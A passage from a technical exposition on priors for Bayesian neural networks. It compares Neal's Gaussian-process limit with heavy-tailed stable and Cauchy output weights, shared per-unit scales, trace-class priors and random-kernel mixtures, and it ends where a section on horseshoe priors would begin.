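Early tests were encouraging for large networks and Gaussian processes. In his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, the basis of the 1996 book, Neal reported good results on small data sets from large networks with priors designed to have a sensible infinite-width limit. In 1997, he cited work by Rasmussen in which Gaussian processes predicted better than several other nonparametric methods on a range of regression tasks. These results are now mostly of historical interest. Neal said Gaussian processes were then practical only up to about a thousand cases, and Winther's argument suggests that the gap opens only when there are enough examples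 for hidden units to specialise.

More recent evidence is mixed. In the image experiments by Baglioni and colleagues described earlier, finite networks did no better than the best infinite-width model. Aitchison, by contrast, treats the poorer performance of infinite Bayesian networks as something a theory has to explain. These views needn't conflict, because Baglioni and colleagues tested networks with a single hidden layer, while Aitchison had deep convolutional networks in mind. Barbier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still not entirely clear whether fully connected Bayesian networks perform better at finite width than in the infinite-width limit.

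Barbier and colleagues also tested their theory on real inputs. They reduced the MNIST images of handwritten digits to 12 × 12 pixels and trained a network to predict the outputs that a random network gave for them. With few examples, the errors the theory predicted differed from the simulated ones, possibly because a few directions account for much of the variation between the images. Because the outputs were artificial, the test doesn't show whether specialised units improve predictions on real tasks.

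Correlations between inputs may explain why the infinite network often does better than Winther's rule suggests. Winther noted that support vector machines, which also use a fixed kernel, recognised handwritten digits well using features of order four. The images had about 400 pixels, so learning features of that order should have required about 400⁴, or 26 billion, examples, but the training sets had only 10,000 to 100,000. Since 10⁴ is 10,000, Winther concluded that the effective number of inputs was only about ten. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and many carry little information. A fixed kernel is at much less of a disadvantage when a task has few effective inputs.

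### Whether a Bayesian should limit the network's size

Winther concluded that limiting a network's complexity is important even for a Bayesian. Neal had argued the opposite in the thesis, where experiments with large networks on small data sets were meant to confirm that the amount of data needn't restrict a network's size. Neal had also answered Winther's objection in advance by arguing that if a small network predicts better than a large one, the large network's prior must be wrong.

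Winther's comparison fits this diagnosis. The data came from the finite network's prior, so no other method could have predicted better on average. The Gaussian process predicted worse because its prior was wrong for these data. A comparison like this cannot show that a large network with a suitable prior would also predict worse.

A network can be large enough to represent a function and still have the wrong prior for learning it. For example, a network with a thousand hidden units can represent Winther's five-unit function exactly if 995 of its output weights are zero. But the independent Gaussian prior makes anything close to this almost impossible. As Winther puts it, an infinite network has a vanishing probability of finding the right solution, even though the prior formally includes it.

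Winther's results support Neal's view that small data sets do not call for small networks. With fewer than 377 examples, the network with five hidden units and the infinite network predict equally well, but with more, the five-unit network predicts better. The best width in this example is that of the true network, whatever the sample size.

In Nguyen and Barbier's theory, hidden units that the data can't reveal act like extra noise. Replacing them with noise of the same variance leaves the error of the best Bayesian prediction unchanged, so removing them doesn't help exact Bayesian inference. Removing them can help when the network is trained with Adam. With 200 inputs, 40,000 examples, and a true network of 100 units whose output weights fall off as 1/i, a narrower network trained with Adam predicted better than one with all 100 units, which used its extra units to fit noise. The best width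 for Adam was close to the number of units that the data could reveal, which grows with the sample size.

Wider networks can predict better, even when trained with Adam. Barbier and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data from a ReLU network with 100 hidden units and equal output weights. A network of the same width got stuck at twice the error of the best Bayesian prediction without specialisation. A network with 500 units reached about 1.2 times that error, as expected from averaging the predictions of five independent posterior samples. The extra width seems to have substituted for Bayesian averaging, but it did not help Adam find the aligned units.

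A Bayesian who suspects that the true network is small can also express this in the prior without choosing a width. Suppose they give equal probability to every width from 1 to 100. The evidence for this mixture is at least a hundredth of the evidence for the best single width, so not knowing the width lowers the log probability of the whole data set by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many examples it contains. This captures most of the benefit that Winther found, and does so by changing the prior, as Neal recommends. But it assumes that a small network with output weights of similar size describes the function well.

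Neal's remedy keeps the number of hidden units unlimited but gives the output weights a heavy-tailed prior, so that a few units can have large weights. Winther compared the finite network only with a Gaussian process, so the result doesn't show whether a wide network with a heavy-tailed prior would also need only a few hundred examples.

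## Heavy-tailed output weights that keep some units large

Neal's main fix is to drop the assumption that each unit's contribution has finite variance. If the distribution of the output weights has heavy enough tails, a few weights stay large no matter how wide the network is, and the units they belong to can represent features. The modeller still doesn't have to limit the width, but the infinite-width limit is no longer a Gaussian process.

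### Stable distributions

A Gaussian keeps its shape when independent copies are added, and the symmetric stable distributions generalise this property. If X_1 to X_n are independent draws from a stable distribution of index α, then

(X_1 + … + X_n) n^(−1/α)

has the same distribution as a single draw. The index lies above 0 and is at most 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and at α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). The average of a thousand Cauchy draws is exactly as spread out as one draw. For every α below 2, the density falls as |x|^−(α+1) far from zero, which is slow enough to make the variance infinite. At α = 1 and below, even the mean does not exist.

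Most stable densities have no simple formula, so mathematicians define the distributions by their characteristic function, the average of exp(itX) for each number t. For a symmetric stable distribution it is

exp(−|ct|^α)

where c sets the scale. (At α = 2, this is a Gaussian with variance 2c².) The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. Adding n copies therefore multiplies the exponent by n, and dividing the sum by n^(1/α) restores it.

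To keep the output finite as the network widens, the scale of the output weights has to shrink as ωH^(−1/α). For Cauchy weights the scale is ω/H, which shrinks much faster than the H^(−1/2) of Gaussian weights. The weights don't have to be exactly stable, because the limit depends only on their tails. Neal points out that with tanh units, a t distribution with α degrees of freedom also works if α is below 2.

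### How many units stay large

A Cauchy weight of scale ω/H exceeds w in size with probability (2/π) arctan(ω/(Hw)). For large H, the expected number of such weights among all H is therefore

2ω/(πw)

which does not depend on the width. With ω = 1, about 6.4 weights exceed 0.1 in size, whether the network has a thousand units or a million. Under the Gaussian prior, the corresponding number is 1.6 at a thousand units and 10^−19 at ten thousand.

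Neal's general rule is that, as H grows, the expected number of output weights near size w tends to a constant times w^−(α+1). The actual number in any range of sizes follows a Poisson distribution in this limit, because each of the H weights independently has only a small chance of falling in that range. Together, the weights tend to a Poisson process, a random scatter of points with this density.

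The next table applies this rule with ω = 1. The last column gives the chance that one unit supplies more than half of Σ_k v_k². For step units, this sum is the variance of the output when the output weights are held fixed. In the limit, the chance is sin(πα/2)/(πα/2).

| Index α | Expected weights above 0.1 in size | Above 1 | Above 10 | Chance that one unit supplies over half of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
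| 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 86% |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 12.6 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 30% |
| 1.9 | 7.6 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The switch needs a unit with an output weight of at least 1. Under the Cauchy prior, a network of any large width has a 47% chance of containing such a unit.

Most output weights are even smaller under a Cauchy prior than under a Gaussian one. At H = 10,000, the median size is 0.0001 for the Cauchy weights and 0.007 for the Gaussian weights. On average, only 64 of the Cauchy weights exceed 0.01 in size. The other 9,936 units together contribute a random function with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so deleting them all would change the output very little.

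A unit chosen in advance is still negligible. Its chance of having a weight above 0.1 is about 6.4/H, and by symmetry every unit is equally likely to be one of the large ones. The hidden features therefore belong to units that we can identify only afterwards, by their weights.

### What the functions look like

With step units and one input, a unit with output weight v makes the function jump by 2v. A function drawn under the Cauchy prior has a few large jumps, more medium-sized ones, and very many too small to see. Der and Lee, in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, plotted a simple version of this, the running total of 10,000 independent draws. The Gaussian draws stayed between about −5 and 5, and their total wandered without visible breaks. Some of the Cauchy draws were in the thousands, and each made the total jump. Smaller values of α concentrate more of the variation in the largest jump, while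 at α = 1.9 most functions look almost Gaussian, with an occasional break.

With tanh units, the jumps become steep slopes whose sharpness depends on the input weights. Neal drew functions from a network with one input and two hidden layers of 100 tanh units each. The output weights had a Cauchy prior of scale 0.01 (ω = 1).

Two hidden layers suit problems with several inputs better than one. A first-layer unit depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, so with two inputs its step runs along a straight line across the whole plane. If the network has only one hidden layer, a large output weight on that unit produces a large step along the entire line, and few real features have this shape.

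Neal's design uses Gaussian weights into the second hidden layer and heavy-tailed weights out of it. When the first layer is wide, the total input to each second-layer unit is a draw from a Gaussian process. After tanh, the unit is close to +1 in some regions of the input space and close to −1 in others, with curved boundaries. The heavy-tailed output weights make a few of these second-layer units important as feature detectors. If the weights into the second layer were also heavy-tailed, each detector would depend mainly on a few first-layer units, and its boundaries would be mostly straight. Neal wrote in 1996 that, for networks with more than one hidden layer, "a combination of Gaussian and non-Gaussian ...". An example in the 2022 talk has two inputs, 500 tanh units in the first layer, 300 in the second, and output weights from a t distribution with α = 0.6.

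### The switch under a Cauchy prior

In an infinitely wide network of step units with uniformly distributed jump locations, Cauchy output weights and no output bias, the change in the function over an interval is a Cauchy variable whose scale is 2ω times the interval's length. Changes over separate intervals are independent.

The table compares this prior with Gaussian ones for the same observations as before.

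| Prior | f(0.5), given −1 at 0 and +1 at 1 | f(0.75), given also +1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One step unit, unknown jump | −1 or +1, equally likely | exactly +1 |
| Cauchy weights, ω = 0.1 | within 0.2 of −1 or +1 with probability 71% | mean 1, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Gaussian weights, ω = 0.1 | mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | mean 1, standard deviation 0.07 |
| Gaussian weights, ω = 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 1, standard deviation 0.71 |

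With ω = 0.1, the Cauchy prior comes close to the single step unit in both columns. Under a Gaussian prior, a large ω implies variation everywhere, including where the function is flat. A small ω spreads the rise from −1 to +1 evenly over the interval and gives a confident prediction near zero in the middle, a value the switch never takes.

A small ω suits the Cauchy prior because large outputs remain possible. At ω = 0.1, the probability that |f(1)| ≥ 1 is 6.3% with Cauchy weights and about 10^−23 with Gaussian weights. If we choose ω to maximise the probability density of the three observations, the Gaussian prior gives ω = 1. With Cauchy weights, the density keeps rising as ω shrinks towards zero, and in that limit the prediction at 0.75 is exactly +1.

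The mean is a poor summary of such a posterior. At x = 0.5 the Cauchy prediction has one peak near −1 and another near +1, but its mean is zero. Der and Lee noticed the same problem for stable processes in general and recommended looking at the whole posterior distribution.

### Convergence at several inputs

Neal proved that the output at any one input has a stable distribution in the limit. He had simulations but no proof for several inputs at once, and knew of no simple way to describe the resulting distribution over functions. In 2005 Der and Lee supplied the proof and a formula.

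Their argument resembles the one for Gaussian weights. Take any weighted sum of outputs, Σ_i t_i f(x_i), and leave out the bias. It equals Σ_j v_j ξ_j, where ξ_j = Σ_i t_i h_j(x_i) depends only on hidden unit j. With stable weights of scale ωH^(−1/α), the characteristic function of one term, evaluated at 1, is

E[exp(−ω^α |ξ|^α / H)] ≈ 1 − ω^α E|ξ|^α / H

The H terms are independent, so we raise this to the power H. The joint characteristic function of the outputs therefore converges to

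exp(−ω^α E|Σ_i t_i h(x_i)|^α)

At α = 2 the expectation contains only the averages E[h(x_i)h(x_k)], so the kernel determines the process. When α < 2, the expectation depends on the whole joint distribution of a hidden unit's values, so two kinds of hidden unit with the same kernel can give different processes. Der and Lee assume bounded hidden units, such as tanh or step units. They also extend the theorem to weights whose distribution is not stable but has tails of the form |x|^−(α+1).

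For step units with Gaussian biases and input weights, they show that the limit behaves locally like Lévy motion, which has stable steps where Brownian motion has Gaussian ones. A step unit takes different values at two nearby inputs x and y only if its jump falls between them, which happens with probability proportional to |x − y|. By the formula, the change in the function then has a scale proportional to |x − y|^(1/α). Changes over separate intervals are independent because no unit can jump in two of them.

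The same theorem applies to Neal's two-layer design if the first layer becomes infinitely wide before the second. The second-layer tanh units are then independent, identically distributed and bounded, and Der and Lee require nothing more of hidden units.

Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, let all the layers widen together and gave every weight and bias a stable distribution with the same α. At a single input, the total entering a unit in layer ℓ + 1 has a stable distribution in the limit, with scale

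σ_(ℓ+1) = (σ_b^α + σ_w^α E|h(G)|^α)^(1/α)

Here G is a stable variable of scale σ_ℓ, h is the function that each unit applies to its total, and σ_w and σ_b are the scales of the weights and biases. For several inputs, they derive a similar recursion for the joint distribution.

The theorem requires h to grow more slowly than its input, which excludes ReLU units. If h grows in proportion to its input, the expectation E|h(G)|^α in the formula is infinite, because a stable variable has an infinite α-th absolute moment when α is below 2. Bordino, Favaro and Fortini (2022) later treated activation functions that grow linearly or faster.

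Heavy tails alone do not restore feature sharing between outputs. If a unit's weights to two outputs are independent, the unit very rarely has a large weight to both. With Cauchy weights and ω = 1, the expected number of units with both weights above 0.1 is about 41/H, or 0.004 at H = 10,000. As with Gaussian weights, the outputs become independent as H goes to infinity, unless all the weights out of a unit share a random scale.

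### Inference with the limit itself

In the 2022 talk, Neal said there was no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting stable process, and added that "actual networks might be useful after all". Neal therefore samples the weights of finite networks by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, nevertheless found a way to compute with the stable limit, at least for one or two inputs. They use the fact that a symmetric stable variable of index α below 2 has the same distribution as

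√s × (a Gaussian variable)

where s is a random positive number from a one-sided stable distribution of index α/2. If we know s, the variable is Gaussian.

The method assumes step units. At a fixed set of inputs, a step unit can only produce certain patterns of −1 and +1. With one input variable and n observations, for example, a pattern is determined by the gap between neighbouring observations in which the unit jumps, and by the direction of the jump. All the units with the same pattern, up to sign, act like one unit, and the sum of their output weights is again a stable variable. The infinite network therefore reduces to a finite sum over patterns. If q_ℓ is the probability of pattern ℓ, and τ_ℓ(x) is its value at x, the outputs are jointly Gaussian given the s's, with kernel

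K_s(x, x′) = ν Σ_ℓ s_ℓ q_ℓ^(2/α) τ_ℓ(x) τ_ℓ(x′)

where ν sets the overall scale. Each pattern has its own s_ℓ. At α = 2 every s_ℓ equals 1, and the kernel is fixed.

The kernel is random when the index is below 2, so data can change it. A large s_ℓ allows the function a large jump in gap ℓ. If the observations on either side of the gap differ greatly, the posterior favours a large s_ℓ there and small values elsewhere. The uncertainty at a new input then depends on the observed values as well as their locations, which is impossible for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

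To sample from the posterior, Loría and Bhadra go through the patterns one at a time, drawing a new s_ℓ from its prior. They always accept the draw if it raises the likelihood, and otherwise accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. They update the noise variance the same way. They then compute a prediction from each resulting kernel with the usual Gaussian process formulas and take the median over all the samples as the final estimate. They choose α and ν by cross-validation, comparing predictions on data held back from training.

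The first test function had one input and three jumps of size 5, and was observed at 40 points with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The stable method had the lowest average absolute error of four methods and followed the jumps closely, while the others smoothed them. Its 90% prediction intervals were also generally narrower than those of a Bayesian Gaussian process. It also performed best on a function of two inputs with jumps along two perpendicular lines. On smooth functions it did about as well as the others.

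Cross-validation selected α = 1.1 for the three-jump function and α = 1.9 for a smooth function of one input. The value 1.9 gives a nearly Gaussian prior, as one would expect for a function without jumps. The pattern was less clear with two inputs, where cross-validation selected α = 1.3 for a smooth function.

The stable method was compared with two Gaussian processes with standard kernels and a 100-unit network with Gaussian priors and an approximate posterior. The comparison left out the Gaussian process that corresponds to step units, which gives the same best guesses as a single step unit in the noise-free switch example. The results therefore show that the stable method handles jumps better than common alternatives, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the heavy tails.

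The advantage was smaller on real data. Loría and Bhadra predicted property values in Taipei from location alone, using ten random splits of 276 properties for training and 138 for testing.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, Bayesian | 0.402 | 0.05 |
| Stable process | 0.415 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian process, maximum likelihood | 0.483 | 0.07 |
| Network of 100 units, Gaussian prior | 0.501 | 0.07 |

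The differences are small compared with the standard errors, so the data do not separate the best two methods.

The main limitation is the number of patterns, which grows as n^I for n points and I inputs. For the three-jump function, 3,000 iterations took 24 seconds, not much more than the Bayesian Gaussian process took. For the function with two perpendicular jumps, the same number of iterations took 22 minutes, compared with 22 seconds for the Gaussian process. Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, report that each iteration takes on the order of n^(I+2) operations, which is 10^24 for a hundred points and ten inputs. Neal's conclusion that one needs actual networks therefore still holds for most practical problems.

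### One random scale for a whole layer

The later paper avoids counting patterns and also handles several hidden layers, but it changes the prior. Every weight except those into the first hidden layer is a finite-variance variable multiplied by √s, where all the weights in a layer share the same scale s. These weights still have infinite variance. Given the scales, a closed formula gives each layer's kernel from the previous layer's, for both step and ReLU units, and the number of inputs no longer appears in an exponent.

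Loría and Bhadra report that their later method predicts better than competing methods in simulations and on benchmark data sets, and runs much faster than their first method. They also show that the kernel stays random in the limit, so the network can learn a representation from data.

However, this prior does not give hidden features in Neal's sense. The common scale cancels from each unit's share of the variance, so the units are as negligible as under a Gaussian prior. The data can adjust only one scale for each input and one for each layer of weights after the first. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers therefore has 12 adjustable scales. The input scales work much like the ρ's of an adjustable kernel, which measure how relevant each input is.

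The common scale of the last layer has particularly little influence. Der and Lee note that multiplying a Gaussian process by a single random number changes the uncertainty of predictions from noise-free data but not their mean. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* cites a similar case in which the posterior converges to a Student-t process because the last layer's variance and the noise variance have an inverse-gamma prior.

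For single units to stay large, the large values must occur independently, in a few weights at a time, so infinite variance in each weight is not enough.

### Learning rates with heavy-tailed weights

*Bayesian neural network priors revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) found heavy-tailed weights in fully connected networks after ordinary training. In convolutional networks, the more striking pattern was correlation between neighbouring weights. Priors that imitated these patterns could improve Bayesian image classification.

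For functions of the form h(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d)) with three or more inputs, no Gaussian process with a fixed kernel reaches the best possible rate at which error falls as data grows. Castillo and Egels proved in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* that deep ReLU networks with heavy-tailed weights achieve nearly the best possible rates in several settings. The posterior adapts automatically to the function's smoothness and to its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it varies. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) describes the result as also covering compositional structure, where Gaussian processes fall short of the best rate.

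Most earlier results of this kind needed a prior on the architecture as well as the weights, for instance one that gave a probability to each width. Castillo and Egels don't need a prior on the architecture, because heavy tails let a large network have most of its weights near zero and still have the few large ones that the function requires. The network can therefore behave like a small one without anyone specifying the size.

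This partly answers the question that Winther's comparison left open, since a large network with a heavy-tailed prior can avoid the slow rates of Gaussian processes. But the theorem is about rates as the sample grows and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show whether such a network would learn Winther's five-unit function from a few hundred examples.

*Leveraging tails for adaptation* studies weights with lighter tails, whose density falls roughly as exp(−|w|^p). The Gaussian has p = 2, the Laplace distribution has p = 1, and smaller p gives heavier tails. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than the data require, the posterior adapts to the smoothness of the function, and its convergence rate approaches the best possible rate as p goes to zero.

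All these distributions have finite variance, so by Neal's result every p gives the same Gaussian process if the weights shrink as H^(−1/2) and the amount of data stays fixed. The benefit of a small p must therefore come from outside that limit. A small p can matter in practice partly because it makes convergence to the limit slow. With step units and p = 1/2, contributions larger than a tenth of the output's standard deviation supply 46% of the variance at H = 1,000, 5% at H = 10,000, and 0.02% at about H = 100,000. With Laplace weights, the share is only 0.008% at H = 10,000.

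Heavy tails can arise even from Gaussian weights. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* that in a finite-width network with ReLU-like units, the tails of a unit's distribution get heavier with each layer. In layer ℓ they fall roughly as exp(−x^(2/ℓ)), which is Gaussian in the first layer and exponential in the second. The effect does not occur with bounded units such as tanh. These tails are lighter than any power law, and they disappear as the layers widen under the usual H^(−1/2) scaling, so adding depth does not replace heavy-tailed output weights.

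### The difficulty of sampling

Heavy-tailed priors make the posterior harder to explore. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Neal uses, moves the weights along simulated trajectories in many small steps, which must be short wherever the probability density changes quickly. The density of a Cauchy weight with scale 1/H has a peak at zero about 1/H wide, and under the prior alone the simulation becomes unstable if its steps are longer than about 1.4/H. But a unit's weight must move a distance of order 1 for the unit to become important. With H = 10,000 hidden units and standard settings, moving that far takes about 7,000 steps.

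Longer steps for large weights would help, but making the step size depend on the weight's current value would cause the simulation to sample from the wrong distribution. Neal makes the same point about step sizes that depend on the current values of the hidden units. His software instead bases step sizes on typical values given the current hyperparameters (such as the standard deviation of a group of weights), and updates the hyperparameters separately.

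Sampling is slow even without this complication. In 2022 Neal reported a run in which a network with 17,457 parameters predicted a biological response from 1,776 measured features of each of 3,000 molecules. Its 4,000 iterations took ten hours on one graphics processor. For a network with 239,370 parameters and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 iterations took 11 days, and only the last 200 used the exact method.

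## Priors that give each hidden unit its own scale

Heavy-tailed output weights let some individual hidden units make large contributions. But if those weights are independent, a unit that matters to one output almost never matters to another. To fix this, Neal gives each hidden unit its own random scale, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. Given the scale, the weights are still Gaussian.

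### One random scale for all the weights leaving a unit

Let v_ja be the weight from hidden unit j to output a. The prior has two stages:

1/σ_j² has a Gamma distribution with shape α/2 and mean 1/s²

v_ja is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_j, independently for each a

Averaging over σ_j gives the m weights leaving a unit a joint density proportional to

(1 + Σ_a v_ja²/(αs²))^(−(α+m)/2)

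For a single weight (m = 1), this is a t distribution with α degrees of freedom and scale s, which is the Cauchy distribution when α = 1. The density depends on the weights only through their squares, so reversing the sign of any weight leaves it unchanged. The weights therefore have independent signs, and their covariance is zero when α > 2 and does not exist otherwise. They are still dependent, because the density does not factor into one term per weight.

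In a network with H = 10,000 hidden units, two outputs and Cauchy output weights of scale 1/H, the expected number of units with weights above 0.1 in size to both outputs is 0.004 if the weights are independent and 3.7 if each unit's weights share a scale. If a unit's weight to the first output is 1, the median size of its weight to the second is 0.0001 with independent weights and 0.58 with a shared scale.

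The hidden units and their scales determine one kernel for all the outputs. If we hold both fixed, the outputs are independent Gaussian processes, each with covariance

K̂(x, x′) = Σ_j σ_j² h_j(x) h_j(x′)

We can learn from data on one output which units have large scales and where those units change, and this applies to every other output, whatever the signs of that output's weights. The prior can therefore represent the belief that the heater and the fan switch at the same unknown temperature, in unknown directions.

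Neal's version still needs α below 2, because weights with finite variance would make every unit negligible again. With only one output, the shared scale is equivalent to giving the weights independent t priors.

### Fixed scales that decrease from unit to unit

A simpler way to keep some units large is to give the units different variances in advance. Suppose the output weight of unit j is Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/j². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6, so the first unit keeps at least 6/π², or about 61%, of the total output-weight variance at any width. In the infinite-width limit, the second unit has 15%, and the first ten together have 94%. The weights are all independent and have finite variance, but Neal's argument does not apply because the units are no longer identically distributed.

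The next table gives the result for other rates of decrease.

| Variance of the j-th output weight, proportional to | First unit's share in the infinite-width limit | Units needed for half of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/j³ | 83% | 1 |
| 1/j² | 61% | 1 |
| 1/j^1.5 | 38% | 2 |
| 1/j^1.1 | 9% | about 580 |
| 1/j | 0% | grows with the width |

Der and Lee proved that independent output weights give a Gaussian process if they satisfy Lindeberg's condition, even when their distributions differ. For Gaussian weights, this means the largest single variance must become a vanishing share of the total variance. They also give a condition that is easier to check, which is that all the weights lie within some fixed bound and their total variance grows without limit. The network then converges to a Gaussian process when divided by the standard deviation of the sum of the weights.

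Variances proportional to 1/j are the borderline case. Their total grows like ln H, so the limit is a Gaussian process, but the first unit still has 10% of the variance at a width of 10,000 and 7% at a million.

Der and Lee's own example of a non-Gaussian limit uses bounded weights, where v_j is +2^(−j) or −2^(−j) with equal probability. With step units, the random signs act like the digits of a random binary number, so the output at any input is uniformly distributed between −1 and +1. The first unit contributes +1/2 or −1/2, and all the others together contribute at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the function always has the same sign as the first unit's contribution. With one input, the function crosses zero only where the first unit jumps, however many other units the network has.

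Unequal variances also let the data change the hidden units. For example, an infinitely wide network of step units can have output-weight variances proportional to 1/j² and a total variance of 1. Given the three noisy observations of the switch used earlier (−1 at x = 0, and +1 at x = 0.5 and x = 1), the posterior probability that a unit jumps left of 0.5 is about 87% for the first unit and about 64% for the second. It was 50.005% for a unit in a network of 10,000 with equal variances.

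The outputs also stay dependent on each other, because the first unit is important to all of them. Over an interval in which each unit has a 10% chance of jumping, the squared changes in two outputs have a correlation of 0.28 even at infinite width, close to the 0.31 for a network with a single hidden unit.

### Trace-class priors

Sell and Singh (2020), in *Trace-class Gaussian priors for Bayesian learning of neural networks with MCMC*, use prior variances that decrease with the unit's index in every layer. The bias of unit i and its weights from the network's inputs have variances proportional to 1/i^α. The weight from unit j of one layer to unit i of the next has variance proportional to 1/(ij)^α. If α is greater than 1, the variances of all the weights in the network have a finite sum, which is what "trace-class" means.

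Under the usual scaling, adding a unit reduces the prior variance of every existing output weight. Sell and Singh object that this changes the prior whenever the network grows, and that the distribution of each weight collapses towards zero, which makes the posterior over weights hard to interpret. Under their prior, adding a unit doesn't change the priors on the existing ones. As units are added, the function computed by a given draw of the weights converges with probability one, so the infinitely wide network has actual weights and is not only a limiting distribution over functions.

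For the function to exist, α only has to exceed 1/2. A late unit has small input weights as well as a small output weight. With tanh units, the variance of its contribution therefore falls as 1/j^(2α), and these variances have a finite sum for any α above 1/2. Sell and Singh need α above 1 for their sampler, a method called preconditioned Crank–Nicolson. It proposes new weights equal to

√(1 − β²) × (current weights) + β × (a fresh draw from the prior)

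The sampler accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing likelihoods, as Loría and Bhadra's does. The step size β doesn't have to shrink as the network widens, whereas simpler samplers slow down with every added weight. *Bayesian Deep Learning with Multilevel Trace-class Neural Networks* (2022) combines the same priors with a multilevel sampler, which does much of its computation on small networks and uses larger ones for corrections.

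Sell and Singh tested the prior by inferring the permeability of an underground rock layer from 33 noisy measurements of water pressure. A trace-class network with 100 tanh units matched the measurements about as well as a Gaussian process prior built from 625 cosine functions, even though the true permeability was itself a sum of those cosine functions, which favoured the Gaussian process. The network's main advantage is with many inputs. Sell and Singh also used it to learn a function of 17 inputs, where a full basis made from products of ten functions per input would have 10^17 coefficients. These tests show that the prior is practical, but they don't measure how much of its performance comes from keeping a few units large.

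The ranking of the units is arbitrary, but this does no harm by itself because the function doesn't depend on which unit we call the first. It can help, because unequal variances make some of the equivalent numberings more probable than others. However, a sampler can then get stuck with an important feature in a low-ranked unit. Sell and Singh suggest proposals that swap two neighbouring units. These leave the function unchanged, so the acceptance probability depends only on the prior. The swaps work at any finite width but are not well defined for the infinite network.

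The sequence of variances is harder to justify than the order of the units. Choosing variances proportional to 1/j² amounts to believing that one unit will dominate. If the true function has five equally important units, like the one in Winther's example, the fifth output weight has to be 2.9 standard deviations from zero. With 20 such units, the twentieth has to be 5.7 standard deviations away. Sell and Singh recommend an α close to 1 for functions that may need many large weights, and used 1.001 in the permeability test. But the closer α is to 1, the less the first units stand out in a very wide network.

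### When random scales give a random kernel

A prior with random scales doesn't have to specify in advance which units are large, or exactly how many. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) developed a general theory of such priors for deep networks. In their priors, the weights leaving unit j are Gaussian with variance λ_j, and the λ's are drawn independently from a common distribution that may change with the width.

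Their theory depends on the sum λ_1 + … + λ_H. As the network widens, this sum converges to a constant a plus a random part. The constant, called the location parameter, comes from the units that become negligible. The random part comes from a Poisson process of λ's that stay large, and the expected number of these in any range of sizes is called the Lévy measure. For one hidden layer, the limiting kernel is

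K(x, x′) = σ_b² + a E[h(x)h(x′)] + Σ_j λ_j h_j(x)h_j(x′)

where the last sum runs over the units that stay large. If the Lévy measure is zero, there are no such units, and the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process. Otherwise the kernel is random, and the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes. In a deep network, one layer with a nonzero Lévy measure is enough.

The table applies this to several distributions of λ_j. The middle column gives the expected number of units whose scale √λ_j exceeds 0.1 in a very wide network.

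| Distribution of λ_j | Units with scale above 0.1 | Limiting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1/H for every unit | 0 | fixed |
| Inverse gamma with finite mean, divided by H | 0 | fixed |
| Inverse gamma with shape 1/2, divided by H² (Neal's version with Cauchy weights) | 8.0 | random |
| 1 with probability 5/H, otherwise 0 | 5 | random |
| Beta with parameters 5/H and 1 | 23 | random |
| Square of a half-Cauchy variable, divided by H² (horseshoe) | 6.4 | random |
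| 1/(2H), plus 1/2 with probability 1/H | 1 | partly fixed, partly random |

A half-Cauchy variable is the absolute value of a Cauchy variable. The second row shows that giving each unit its own random scale isn't enough to keep single units from becoming negligible. If the scales have a finite mean and their distribution changes with width only by a factor of 1/H, their differences average out. The fourth and fifth rows show that single units can stay non-negligible without infinite variance. In both, λ_j never exceeds 1, but its distribution concentrates near zero as the network widens, while a few units keep values of ordinary size. The prior in the last row would suit a mostly smooth function with an occasional jump, because it adds about one large unit to an ordinary Gaussian process.

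A single random scale for a whole layer also gives a random kernel, as in Loría and Bhadra's later method, but then the data can only make the whole kernel larger or smaller. When each unit has its own scale, the data can also change the kernel's shape, by favouring large units that jump in the right places. Moving a few large units reduces the prior probability no more in a wide network than in a narrow one, unlike moving thousands of equally small units.

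### Deleting the small units

If a few units supply nearly all of the output, we can delete the others. Lee and colleagues call such weights compressible and analyse the error that this pruning causes. Suppose a network has 10,000 step units and we keep the 100 with the largest scales. If all the scales are equal, keeping any 100 units loses 99% of the output's expected variance. With horseshoe scales, the 9,900 deleted units have a total variance of about 0.004, while the median total for the whole network is 1.4, so the loss in a typical network is about 0.3%.

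For large networks with horseshoe scales, the deleted variance is about 0.4 divided by the number of units kept, almost regardless of the original width. If we keep a fixed percentage of the units, the deleted variance goes to zero as the network widens. With a positive location parameter a, some variance is always lost, because part of the output comes from units that are all equally small.

These are properties of the prior, and a posterior could need more units. Lee and colleagues also compared priors on the MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They reported that the random-kernel priors had advantages for compression on these datasets too.

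### Horseshoe priors on hidden units

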